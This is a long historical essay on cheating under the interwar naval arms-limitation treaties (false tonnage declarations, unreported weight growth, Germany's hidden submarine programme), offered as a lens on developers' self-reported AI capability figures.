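# What cheating on the interwar naval treaties suggests about false declarations of AI capability

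## What did the interwar naval treaties limit, and what did states have to report?

The interwar naval treaties, beginning in 1919, limited the size, guns and in some cases number of warships the main sea powers could own. From 1922, each government calculated the weight of its own ships and reported it to the others. Some AI rules now similarly rely on developers to report how much computing went into a model and how it scored on tests. The naval treaties offer nearly two decades of experience with self-reported figures that the other parties had few means of checking.

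A *declaration* here is a statement a state or company makes about its own ships or AI systems because a rule or promise requires it. *Verification* means checking a declaration against evidence the declarer does not control. *Enforcement* is what happens to a party once someone establishes that it broke the rule or promise.

### The limits, treaty by treaty

The victors of the First World War imposed the earliest limits, on Germany alone. The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* reproduces this part of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) with later notes. Germany could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission, with at most 15,000 men and no submarines. A new armoured ship could displace no more than 10,000 tons, a light cruiser 6,000, a destroyer 800 and a torpedo boat 200. The drafters expressed these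 tonnage limits only as "displacement" and did not specify what to count in a ship's weight.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, all victors in the First World War, signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. The United States and Japan were planning large new fleets, and Britain, which would once have outbuilt them, was nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Germany was left out because the Treaty of Versailles had already disarmed it, and Russia because it was in chaos.

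The treaty text, printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, was strictest on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It capped each power's total capital-ship tonnage. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre, and with a few exceptions no power could start building one for ten years. The treaty also capped each power's total aircraft carrier tonnage and limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, though each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons.

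The delegates agreed on much less for smaller warships. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, and they ended up setting no limit on how many such ships a power could have. They did limit each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies were soon designing "treaty cruisers" up to those limits.

The London treaty of 22 April 1930 closed that gap for three of the five powers. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced on NavWeaps, set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in Part III, which only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan agreed to. Part III also capped the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches at 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Commonwealth and 12 for Japan. France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty but never became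 parties to it, according to the U.S. State Department. The treaty extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

Total tonnage allowed, in long tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
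| Cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no total | no total |
| Cruisers, smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no total | no total |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no total | no total |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no total | no total |

Germany joined the system separately, through an exchange of notes with Britain on 18 June 1935. The notes fixed the German fleet at 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's total tonnage, a ratio meant to be permanent and to apply, in principle, to each category of ship except submarines. Under the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Germany had the right to full parity in submarines but promised to stay at 45 per cent unless it gave notice and discussed the matter first. Measured against the British submarine ceiling of 1930,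 45 per cent came to about 23,700 tons. The agreement contradicted the Treaty of Versailles, which barred Germany from having any submarines.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended the treaty on 31 December 1936, the same day the 1930 limits were due to expire. Japan attended the next conference, in London, but walked out when the British and Americans refused it naval equality, as Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) recounts. The United States, France and most of the British Commonwealth signed the resulting treaty without Japan on 25 March 1936.

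This second London treaty limited the size of each ship but set no national totals. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists limits of 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 for a carrier, 8,000 for a new cruiser and 2,000 for a submarine. Guns on capital ships were limited to 14 inches, but only if all five Washington powers agreed by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches.

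The treaty took effect on 29 July 1937, seven months after the older limits lapsed. Britain signed agreements on similar terms with Germany and the Soviet Union that month and with Poland in 1938, and Italy joined the treaty itself in December 1938. Japan remained outside, and in June 1938 the parties raised the capital-ship limit to 45,000 tons because they believed Japan was building ships of more than 35,000 tons.

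### Standard displacement

The naval treaties from 1922 onwards relied on a common measure of a ship's displacement. Displacement is the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. For a large warship, it can vary by thousands of tons depending on what is on board, and each navy had its own way of stating it. The Washington delegates therefore defined *standard displacement* as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including guns, ammunition, food, the crew's fresh water and any other stores it would carry in war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is the water that the boilers turn into steam. The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.

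Oddly, fuel and reserve feed water did not count towards the limit. A more obvious method would have been to count a fixed share of all consumables, perhaps half or two-thirds, but Naval Gazing explains that the American delegates objected. Their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed much more fuel than, say, an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to get range. Leaving out fuel and feed water reduced this handicap but did not remove it, because a long-range ship still needs a hull big enough to hold the oil.

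A warship's standard displacement was its weight when ready for sea with a full crew and all its ammunition, but no fuel. No ship ever floated in that condition, so nobody could check the figure by reading the draught marks on the hull on an agreed day. It had to be calculated by starting from the ship in some real condition and adding or subtracting weights, and the builder's government held the records of that calculation.

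The definition also left some of those weights open. For example, it did not say how many weeks of food a ship carries "in war". In Hansard (1931), the record of the British Parliament, Commander Bellairs asked what period the Admiralty used for provisions and fresh water, and whether other naval powers used the same one. The answer to a related question, about war stores, was that the Admiralty had "no reason to suppose" that any signatory left them out. The Admiralty was relying on trust and offered no check to support it.

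The new measure did not apply to ships already complete in 1922, which kept their existing national tonnage ratings. The Admiralty explained this rule to another member who had pointed out that remeasuring the ships would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage (Hansard, 1929). A table of fleets in the 1920s therefore combined tonnages under the new measure with older national ratings.

### What governments had to report, and when

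Under the Washington treaty each power had to send the others five kinds of information:

- the names of the capital ships and carriers it meant to replace
- the date on which its government authorised the replacements
- the date of laying each keel, the first structural step in building a ship
- the standard displacement of each new ship to be laid down, with its waterline length, beam (greatest width) and mean draught (depth below the waterline)
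- the date of completion, with the same measurements as they stood on that date

The 1922 treaty set no reporting deadline beyond "promptly", and for a government's own navy it required reports only on capital ships and carriers. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons, but a government building one for itself did not have to report its displacement. It did have to report the particulars of any warship it built for a country outside the treaty. The 1930 treaty required its parties to report the displacement, dimensions and largest gun of warships other than capital ships and carriers, within one month of laying the keel and again within one month of completion. France and Italy never became parties, so this requirement did not bind them.

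The 1936 treaty went much further, and its timetable began before construction did:

- In the first four months of each year, every party sent the others its annual building programme, with the number of ships in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun.
- At least four months before laying a keel, it sent a list of particulars for that ship.
- It reported the date of the keel-laying as soon as possible afterwards.
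- Within a month of completion it sent the whole list again, as the finished ship stood.
- Every January it reported important alterations to ships under construction or already in service.

The list of particulars had fifteen entries, which covered the ship's name and category; its standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught; its designed horsepower and speed, type of machinery and type of fuel; the number and calibre of guns of 3 inches and above, and the approximate number of smaller guns; the number of torpedo tubes; whether it could lay mines; and the approximate number of aircraft it would carry. If a government changed anything important on the list before laying the keel, it had to notify the others and wait another four months. The other governments had to keep the particulars confidential until the government that supplied them published them.

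These entries allowed a rough test of one number against the others. Thirty-five cubic feet of seawater weigh one long ton, so

displacement ≈ length × beam × draught × C ÷ 35,

with the dimensions in feet and C standing for the share of that rectangular box which the hull actually fills. An imaginary cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, with a draught of 20 feet and C at 0.5, comes out at about 10,300 tons. A declaration of 8,000 tons, the 1936 limit for a new cruiser, would look wrong with those dimensions. But C was not on the list, and every other figure came from the same government. If it declared a draught of 15.5 feet for the same ship, the formula would give about 7,970 tons, just inside the limit. The particulars could expose a clumsy declaration, then, while a consistent set of false numbers would pass.

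British admirals had wanted the 1935 Anglo-German agreement partly to get solid information about German building, but the notes of that June contain no reporting clause. Germany's written duty to report came two years later, in Part III of the Anglo-German agreement of 17 July 1937. The memorandum with which the German Government denounced the arrangement in 1939 confirms this.

### No inspectors

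Of these treaties, only Versailles provided for full verification. The articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* allowed a naval commission of the victorious powers to send its members anywhere in Germany as often as it liked. Germany had to hand over any documents the commission thought necessary, including warship designs, and pay the commission's costs. The commission dissolved on 30 September 1924, nearly four years before Germany laid down its first new armoured ship. Afterwards the Council of the League of Nations could still order an investigation by majority vote, a right set out in the State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*.

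None of the treaties that the naval powers negotiated among themselves created a control agency, according to Burns and Urquidi's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), written for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their study of the negotiations "failed to reveal that such agencies were even considered". The United States and Britain had already argued against international controls at Versailles, preferring to leave each nation responsible for its own compliance. France was keener on inspection but had much less influence in the naval talks.

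Otherwise, states relied on good faith and, apparently, on naval attachés, the officers each navy posted to its embassies abroad. Burns and Urquidi could only infer the attachés' role, mainly from how rarely anyone complained of having too little information to judge compliance. The exception they found concerned bases rather than ships. American officers suspected Japan of fortifying its Pacific islands, which hardly any foreigner could visit, and they came to want inspections after first scorning them.

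The drafters also provided little for false declarations. By tradition, a breach by one party released the others once they detected it. The Washington treaty added a right to call a conference if circumstances changed. The two London treaties added escalator clauses, which let a party, after giving notice, exceed certain limits in response to shipbuilding by a state outside the treaty. None of these provisions explicitly covered a party that misreported its own ships.

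Burns and Urquidi did not think the omission had done much harm, because the signatories appeared to them to have honoured the naval treaties. Half a century later, Naval Gazing defended the treaties as worthwhile but treated "extensive cheating by the Japanese, Italians and Germans" as established fact.

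## How did navies build ships heavier than they declared?

Germany, Italy and Japan all built warships that were heavier than they declared, mostly by 10 to 20 per cent. The United States built two aircraft carriers 9 per cent over their listed weight and defended this as a matter of interpretation. A navy could create such a gap by stretching a definition, by letting a ship grow heavier during design and building without correcting the figure, or by sending a figure it knew to be false. Some ships involved more than one of these methods.

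Standard displacement, in long tons:

| Ship or class | Declared | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bismarck (Germany, battleship) | 35,000 | 41,673–42,600 | +19 to +22% |
| Littorio class (Italy, battleships) | 35,000 | 39,877–40,345 | +14 to +15% |
| Lexington class (United States, carriers) | 33,000 | 36,000 | +9% |
| Nelson class (Britain, battleships) | 35,000 (limit) | 33,313–33,730 | −5 to −4% |
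| Zara class (Italy, 8-inch cruisers) | 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | +13 to +17% |
| Trento class (Italy, 8-inch cruisers) | 10,000 (limit) | 10,339–10,344 | +3% |
| Myōkō class (Japan, 8-inch cruisers) | 10,000 (limit) | 11,633 | +16% |
| Takao class (Japan, 8-inch cruisers) | 10,000 (limit) | 11,350 | +14% |
| Pensacola class (United States, 8-inch cruisers) | 10,000 (limit) | 9,100 | −9% |
| Mogami class (Japan, 6.1-inch cruisers) | 8,500 | 9,500–11,169 | +12 to +31% |

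Limits shown in the table are the treaty maximums for those ships, not reported figures. The 10,000 tons for the Zara class was an official rating, since no treaty required Italy to report its cruisers' displacement. The table omits Yamato, Japan's giant battleship, because Japan had left the treaties by then and kept the ship secret instead of declaring its weight.

Published tonnages often differ because they measure different things. The range for the Zara class covers four ships, from Fiume, the lightest, to Gorizia, the heaviest, and the Littorio range runs from Vittorio Veneto to Roma. Some figures are in metric tons, which are slightly smaller than long tons, so Littorio's 40,081 can appear as 40,724. For Bismarck, NavWeaps lists 41,673 tons but elsewhere puts the excess over the limit at 7,600 tons, which implies 42,600. The larger number comes from a passage about the design stage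 and may be an earlier estimate.

Mogami has the widest range because 9,500 tons was its design weight and 11,169 tons was its weight on trials. A ship on trials normally carries some fuel, which standard displacement excludes, so the trial weight may overstate the excess. But one common estimate of Mogami's standard displacement is almost as high, at about 11,000 tons.

The blogger behind Naval Gazing estimates, in a comment under the blog's history of the Washington treaty, that a navy could hide "maybe 30% overweight" behind false draught figures, and that anything more would look increasingly like cheating. This is a rough judgement, but it fits the table.

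### Stretching a definition

The United States laid down six Lexington-class battlecruisers in 1919 and 1920. The Washington treaty cancelled them but let each power turn two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had proposed this exception. American designers then found that the two converted ships would each weigh nearly 36,000 tons. Halving the engine power would have brought them within the limit but made them about seven knots slower, which the navy would not accept.

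The American navy justified the extra 3,000 tons with a clause about modifying existing ships. The treaty banned the rebuilding of "retained capital ships or aircraft carriers" except to protect them against air and submarine attack. For that purpose a power could "equip existing tonnage with bulge or blister or anti-air attack deck protection", adding up to 3,000 tons per ship. (A bulge is an extra compartment along the side of the hull that keeps a torpedo's explosion away from the main hull.) Britain and the United States had wanted this clause to modernise their older battleships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The American navy held that it also covered protection fitted to Lexington and Saratoga while they were under construction.

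The treaty's wording gives the American reading little support. In the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, the article on carriers describes the hulls available for conversion as ships "which would otherwise be scrapped", which is nearly the opposite of retained ships. The same article sets a maximum of 33,000 tons for each carrier and mentions no further allowance. In the reading's favour, the hulls did exist in 1922, and the conversion did improve their protection against torpedoes. No other power challenged the reading.

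The choice of definition could change a ship's stated weight by thousands of tons. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* reproduces a preliminary plan that went to the Secretary of the Navy on 22 April 1922, eleven weeks after the treaty was signed. The plan lists a normal displacement of 38,830 tons and a treaty displacement of 33,000. For almost their whole careers, the navy listed the finished ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk", as Naval Gazing puts it, so careful readers could at least see that the figure was qualified.

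The allowance also saved tonnage under the national limit. According to *Carrier Evolution IV*, the United States counted the pair as 66,000 tons of the 135,000 it was allowed for carriers, which left 69,000 for later ships. At their real weight, they would have used 72,000 tons and left 63,000.

The rebuilding clause caused a second argument because it prohibited changes to the "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. As aiming equipment improved, navies wanted to raise their older guns to a steeper angle to shoot further. The Americans at first thought the clause prohibited this, but later accepted the British view that it did not. At London in 1930 the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive modernisation than the Washington delegates had envisaged, and Japan promptly began rebuilding its older battleships on a much larger scale.

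France had less need to argue because the treaty gave it a written exception. Within the same 3,000 tons, France and Italy could thicken the side armour of their existing capital ships and fit bigger guns, up to 16 inches. The other powers could do neither, except that Britain could finish the armour work it had already begun on one ship, Renown.

Britain could declare a lower displacement for its battleships by not counting water used as protection. Some battleships had compartments along their sides, below the waterline, that the crew could fill with water to absorb the force of a torpedo. The definition of standard displacement did not mention this water, so a navy could keep the compartments dry in peacetime and leave it out of the calculation, which Naval Gazing calls a decent dodge. But the treaty was supposed to describe a ship equipped for war, and a captain expecting torpedoes would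 presumably fill the compartments.

Fighting Ships of the World's *Nelson battleships (1927)* gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the effect of not counting the protective water. Nelson had a standard displacement of 33,313 tons, about 1,700 tons under the 35,000-ton limit, and a full displacement of 41,250 tons "with buoyancy spaces filled". Oil accounts for 3,805 tons of the difference, which leaves about 4,100 tons for the reserve feed water, the water in the side compartments and anything else outside the standard condition. If the protective water made up more than two-fifths of that remainder, counting it would have put the ship over the limit.

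Self-interest had shaped the definition from the start. The Americans had objected to counting fuel, but according to Military Wiki, the British got both fuel and feed water excluded by arguing that their ships had to carry more of each to serve a scattered empire. Both navies stood to gain from the exclusion, whichever of them was responsible for it.

Navies may also have used smaller tricks. A reader commenting on Naval Gazing alleges that the United States reclassified half the ammunition storage in one class of cruiser as "emergency reserves", but gives neither the class nor a source. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, did not need this trick because they came out 900 tons under the limit.

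### Weight growth that nobody reported

A designer estimates a warship's weight by adding up thousands of items, years before the ship is launched. Steel plates then arrive slightly too thick, equipment turns out heavier than its maker promised, and the naval staff asks for more guns. Each addition is small, but together they can push a ship designed within the treaty limit well over it.

Japan's Myōkō class, built between 1924 and 1929, seems to have exceeded the treaty limit in this way. The designers planned for 11,850 metric tons at "two-thirds trial" displacement, which includes part of the ship's fuel. The finished ships came out at about 13,500, which was 1,650 metric tons (about 1,620 long tons) over the plan. If the designers had aimed for exactly 10,000 long tons in the treaty condition, the same growth would bring the ship to about 11,620, very close to the published 11,633.

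The extra weight was probably unintentional, since it made the ships handle less well at sea and cut their range from 8,000 nautical miles to 7,000. A navy that had decided to cheat by 1,600 tons would have designed a hull to carry them. The ships were overweight because the Japanese navy had asked for ten 8-inch guns, more than any other cruiser carried at the time, on a hull that the treaty limited to 10,000 tons.

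Japan had no duty to report its cruisers' displacement when the first of these ships broke the size limit, so its silence was not yet a false declaration. Displacement became more important in 1930, when the London treaty allowed Japan a total of 108,400 tons for at most 12 cruisers with 8-inch guns. At 10,000 tons each, the four Myōkōs and the four Takaos would take up 80,000 tons and leave 28,400 for four smaller ships. At their published actual weights, which were 14 to 16 per cent higher, the eight would take up about 91,900 tons and leave 16,500. That is about 4,100 tons for each of the other four, far too little for a cruiser with 8-inch guns, so a fleet of 12 would have exceeded Japan's allowance.

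British, American and French battleships also grew heavier. According to Naval Gazing, "basically all of the treaty battleships completed overweight", including Britain's King George V class and France's Richelieu, because they entered service after the outbreak of war had ended the limits. Unlike Myōkō's, their growth broke no rule still in force. NavWeaps lists Richelieu at 46,797 tons and Anson, of the King George V class, at 45,360 in 1945, but these are loaded weights. Comparing them with the 35,000-ton limit would exaggerate the growth and make almost any battleship appear falsely declared.

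### Figures known to be false

Bismarck's designers found that their final design was far above 35,000 tons and looked for ways to reduce its weight. According to NavWeaps, the designers could replace the four twin turrets with triple or quadruple ones, fit smaller main guns, use one set of secondary guns against both ships and aircraft, or make the armour thinner and less extensive. The German naval authorities opposed all these changes. They chose instead to build a ship of 42,000 tons and deceive the British and Americans about its size.

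A heavier ship sits deeper in the water, so a navy that understated a ship's weight also had to understate its draught. Germany reported a draught of 25 feet 11 inches, when the real figure at standard displacement was about 28 feet 6 inches.

The formula for checking a declaration, length × beam × draught × C ÷ 35, gives a rough measure of how well the false declaration hid Bismarck's excess tonnage. C is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills. Bismarck actually measured 792.5 feet by 118.1 feet by 28.5 feet and displaced 41,673 tons, which gives a C of about 0.55. With the reported draught and the same C, the formula gives about 37,800 tons. So if Germany gave the true length and beam, the false draught concealed a little over half the excess. To accept the declared tonnage, a foreign constructor would have had to assume a C of about 0.50, a finer hull than the ship really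 had.

The Germans also expected the limit to rise. They were convinced that Japan would reject the 1936 treaty and that this would free other powers to build 45,000-ton ships from April 1937. Japan did reject it, but the treaty powers didn't raise the limit above Bismarck's real weight until June 1938. The false figures were still in circulation when Germany launched the ship eight months later, in February 1939, which suggests that a false declaration is awkward to correct even after the true figure becomes legal.

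Italy made a similar choice with the Littorio class. Its designers had tried designs for much smaller battleships, including ones of 23,000 and 26,500 tons, before the navy settled on a ship with nine 15-inch guns that would displace more than 40,000 tons. Italy laid down the first two in October 1934, while the Washington treaty was still in force. The treaty required Italy to report the standard displacement of each new battleship, and Italy reported 35,000 tons.

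Mogami combined a false figure with unplanned growth. Japan declared 8,500 tons for a design of 9,500, so 1,000 tons of the gap existed before the ship did. If the finished ship displaced about 11,000 tons, the other 1,500 crept in later. The individual limit cannot explain the lie, since even 9,500 tons was legal for a cruiser. But the 1930 treaty also capped Japan's total for cruisers with smaller guns at 100,450 tons. Four ships at 8,500 tons count for 34,000 of that total, and four at 9,500 count for 38,000, so a low declaration left room for other ships. (Japan also designed the class so that it could later exchange the 6.1-inch guns for 8-inch ones.)

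### What the extra tons bought

Once a treaty caps a ship's weight, the designer is working to a budget:

hull + machinery + armour + guns and ammunition + crew and stores ≤ 10,000 tons.

To keep a ship within a weight limit, designers have to offset any weight they add in one place by removing it from another. Extra speed adds weight especially quickly, because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A ship of the same size needs about 40 per cent more power to reach 36 knots than to reach 32, and heavier engines to supply it.

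Two classes of Italian cruiser show the trade-off. The Trento class, which Italy designed in 1923, had eight 8-inch guns, engines of 150,000 horsepower for a speed of 36 knots, and a belt of side armour only 70 millimetres thick. The design came to about 10,340 tons, slightly over the limit. Some Italian officers thought these ships too weak for combat even before they were finished, and asked for a successor with the same guns, a 200-millimetre belt and a speed of at least 32 knots.

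The designers soon found that they could not do this on 10,000 tons. The naval command let them exceed the limit but told them to save weight wherever they could. The designers thinned the belt to 150 millimetres, removed the torpedo tubes, changed the shape of the hull and replaced four propellers with two, driven by light machinery. The resulting Zara class carried three times as much armour as the Trentos and was still at least 1,300 tons over the limit. The navy gained some of that protection by giving up four knots of speed and 55,000 horsepower, not by cheating. But the class was among the best protected of the 1930s, and a navy that respected the limit could not have built it with the same guns and speed.

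Other navies used their excess tonnage differently. Germany used it to keep Bismarck's four twin turrets, separate sets of secondary guns and thick armour. Mogami's designers fitted fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes and engines for 37 knots into a ship that was supposed to weigh 8,500 tons. Without 3,000 extra tons, the Lexington carriers would have been seven knots slower.

Any binding weight limit tempts navies to exceed it, because they want armour, speed and guns rather than tonnage itself, and of these the treaties set a numerical limit only on guns. The 10,000-ton limit for cruisers was based on existing ships, the British Hawkins class. Once it was law, rival navies expected one another to use all of it. A designer who stopped at 9,500 tons gave up 500 tons of fighting power, but could gain that much by going to 10,500 and hope that nobody would notice.

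Designers could also legally save weight on things the treaty did not measure. They could make the hull plating thinner, weld it instead of riveting it, or leave smaller margins for stability and strength, none of which would appear in a declaration. Japanese designers relied heavily on these methods, and people died as a result.

### Tomozuru and the Fourth Fleet

In 1931 the Japanese navy wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers but had no room for them under the London treaty's limit on total destroyer tonnage. It ordered torpedo boats instead, because the treaty did not count ships under 600 tons. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents, reports that the staff wanted the boats to make 30 knots, travel 3,000 miles without refuelling, and carry four torpedo tubes and three 12.7-centimetre guns in the same type of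 turret as a full destroyer. The builders used light alloys and welding to save weight and held the design to 527 tons.

Builders normally weighed the material as it went into a warship, but they checked the weight of Chidori, the first of its class, only after the launch in April 1933. It was 30 tons too heavy, about 6 per cent, and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. When the crew tried a moderate turn at 28 knots that autumn, the ship rolled more than 30 degrees. The navy added bulges to the sides, repeated the turn successfully and accepted the ship.

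Tomozuru, which had the same alterations, was finished on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it capsized in rough seas off Sasebo while returning from an exercise, and 100 of its crew died. It was carrying all its torpedoes but little fuel or water, which sit low in a hull and steady it. This is one of the most dangerous conditions for a top-heavy ship. By coincidence, it was also close to the condition in which ships were weighed under the naval treaties, with all ammunition aboard and no fuel.

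An inquiry under Admiral Kichisaburō Nomura reported within three weeks and blamed the lack of stability. The navy then reviewed its whole fleet, drew up a separate remodelling plan for every vessel, and carried out the plans during 1934 and 1935. It also completely reconsidered the designs of all ships under construction.

After the review of the ships' stability, the next accident concerned the strength of their hulls. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet was on manoeuvres about 250 miles east of Japan when it met a typhoon. Waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yūgiri. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, records damage to every ship in the storm. Several were the same treaty-era ships that had come out overweight, including Myōkō, whose rivets loosened amidships, and Mogami, whose main bow structure began to give way after only two months in service.

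The investigators found two causes. Shipbuilders of the time calculated a ship's strength by assuming a wave 20 times as long as it was high, but the storm waves were only about 10 times as long as they were high. Such steep waves are fairly common near Japan, and they raised the stress on the destroyers by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent towards the bow. The second cause was that the ships had become considerably heavier than planned, and the designers had already thinned the structure at both ends to save weight. If the builders had kept to the original plan, the stress from normal waves would not have been especially high.

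The navy had been warned in July 1935, when an officer examining Murakumo, a destroyer of the same type, found wrinkles in its plating and concluded that the ship was seriously short of strength. He recommended that the navy reconsider sending these destroyers on the manoeuvres. His superior rejected the proposal, fearing that it would look like a blunder by the authorities, and the navy strengthened only Murakumo. After the typhoon it concealed the whole affair, including the weather. People inside the Japanese navy had also not welcomed the internal figures that would have shown foreign governments how overloaded its ships were.

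Strengthening the fleet took until the end of 1938. Dockyards removed the plating, decks and bridges from most of the smaller ships and rebuilt the structure underneath. They went back to rivets where strength mattered most.

All this steel made the ships heavier still. Japan added bulges to Mogami and its sister Mikuma, and to the two ships of the class still under construction. The class rose to about 11,200 tons and lost two knots. The Myōkōs gained 680 tons between 1934 and 1936, partly from larger bulges and partly from new weapons, and also slowed down. The light carrier Ryūjō had become top-heavy when the navy added a second hangar during construction, and Old Tokyo's *I.J.N. light aircraft carrier Ryujo, c. 1935* describes how it went back to the dockyard for a stronger keel, ballast and bulges. After the treaties lapsed, Japan fitted the Mogamis with 8-inch guns and yet more bulges,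 and by then they displaced over 13,000 tons, about 50% more than Japan had declared.

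## How were designs and whole programmes hidden?

A government that declares a false tonnage for a ship still reveals that the ship exists. Germany and Japan also hid things that no declaration would have covered, such as a design office in another country, a secret budget, or the guns a cruiser would carry a few years later.

Historians know the German methods in detail because the Allies captured the navy's files. Prosecutors at Nuremberg used the files against Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy from 1928 to 1943. Exhibit C-156, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919-1935* (Schuessler, 1937), was the navy's own account of how it had evaded the Treaty of Versailles. Schuessler compiled it for the naval high command, which printed it as a secret book. It went to senior naval commands and to nobody outside the navy, according to an interrogation read to the International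 Military Tribunal (1945).

Schuessler wrote partly to honour the officers involved. He also seems to have run the navy's budget department until 1934, so he was praising work he had helped to fund. This makes his judgements of how much each officer achieved somewhat less reliable. But he had little reason to invent firms, dates and sums for readers who had taken part themselves.

### Submarines designed in The Hague

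The Versailles ban on submarines left Germany's submarine designers without work. In 1920 the navy let two shipyards sell Japan the plans of large wartime submarines. In 1922, with the consent of the navy's chief, three yards founded a design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"). It was legally a Dutch company and had a staff of about 30. Its technical director had been chief submarine designer at the Germania yard in Kiel. Schuessler explained in C-156 that the navy wanted to keep a team of designers together and their skills in use by having them work for foreign customers (German text, printed at length in International Military Tribunal, 1949).

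IvS won its first order in 1925, for two 500-ton submarines that a Rotterdam yard would build for Turkey. French and Italian competitors had offered much lower prices. IvS got the contract only because Captain Walter Lohmann, head of the navy's Sea Transport Department, gave it a subsidy of almost a million marks. The department also promised help in bad years, and in return took a 28 per cent share in the consortium behind IvS and the right to chair it.

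The navy dealt with IvS through a sham company in Berlin called Mentor Bilanz. From June 1927 the company had a technical department, which was really the navy's secret submarine desk. The navy used fictitious invoices to pay for its work from a fund meant for experiments.

In Spain the German navy went further and had a submarine built to its own requirements. Wilhelm Canaris, a naval officer who later ran German military intelligence, won the support of the king and the dictator Primo de Rivera. The official builder was a Spanish industrialist, Horacio Echevarrieta, at his yard in Cádiz, but IvS drew the plans and the Rotterdam yard prepared the material. The German navy pretended to dismiss one of its constructors, who then went to Cádiz to run the work. Echevarrieta contributed about a fifth of the boat's value, and needed German credit to do so. The German navy paid the rest in the name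 of IvS.

The 750-ton boat began its trials in 1931. Its crew were mostly German officers, engineers, foremen and shipbuilding students who had never served in a submarine. Spain had promised to buy it, but the monarchy fell that year and the promise lapsed. The Germans sold the boat to Turkey at the end of 1934 for less than it had cost. Schuessler counted the loss as the price of the drawings for a modern submarine whose early faults the navy had already corrected. The boat became the model for U 25 and U 26.

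Finland provided the model for the smaller boats. Karl Bartenbach, a retired German submarine officer, had worked there as a naval adviser since 1924 and had arranged for Finnish yards to build four submarines to IvS designs. In 1930 he secured a fifth, of 250 tons, and Raeder approved 1.5 million marks for it. The German navy wanted a type small, cheap and simple enough that it could prepare the parts for many boats without attracting attention and then assemble them very quickly. The designers could use only simple, proven equipment. During the trials in the summers of 1933 and 1934, serving German officers in disguise learned to operate the boat. The Finnish navy then bought it for its full value.

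This boat was the model for U 1 to U 24. The navy had their parts made between 1933 and 1935, before it ordered them to be assembled. Igewit, the firm that had replaced Mentor Bilanz, rented a large warehouse at a Kiel shipyard and filled it with machinery for twelve submarines. It also had a closed shed built where workers could assemble six boats at once, out of sight. In 1932 the navy had opened a submarine school. Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, a captured outline for a longer work, lists the school as "disguised as an anti U-boat school". The pupils practised steering at depth on a simulator and had a full set of submarine engines to learn on.

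Hitler announced on 16 March 1935 that Germany would rearm openly, and Britain accepted German submarines in the agreement of 18 June. The first new U-boat entered service eleven days later, and twelve were in service with trained crews by 1 October. The larger U 25 and U 26 took nine and ten months to assemble, even with their parts made in advance. A navy that had started designing in March could not have built submarines nearly this fast.

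Even if Germany had owed a declaration at the time, very little of this work would have appeared in it, because the boats officially belonged to foreign navies or to a Spanish businessman. The Netherlands, Finland and Spain were outside the naval treaties, so they did not have to report the work to the naval powers either.

A prosecutor told the International Military Tribunal that Raeder had said under interrogation that the navy tried to keep to the letter of Versailles while still making progress. That could be argued for the drawing work in The Hague, but it is much harder to defend for a warehouse in Kiel full of submarine machinery.

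### The Lohmann funds

Captain Lohmann's subsidy to IvS came from special funds that the navy had kept when the war was wound up. The funds grew in 1923, when the German government released emergency money after France occupied the Ruhr. The head of the navy gave Lohmann general authority to manage them. Lohmann, whose father had run one of Germany's largest shipping lines, invested them like a businessman.

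The navy could not appear as the investor, so Lohmann set up a company called Navis to act for it. The best disguised of his military projects was probably a fleet of fast motor boats, which the Allies would have treated as a breach if the navy had ordered them itself. The International Military Tribunal text of C-156 shows how he built up each part of it as a civilian business:

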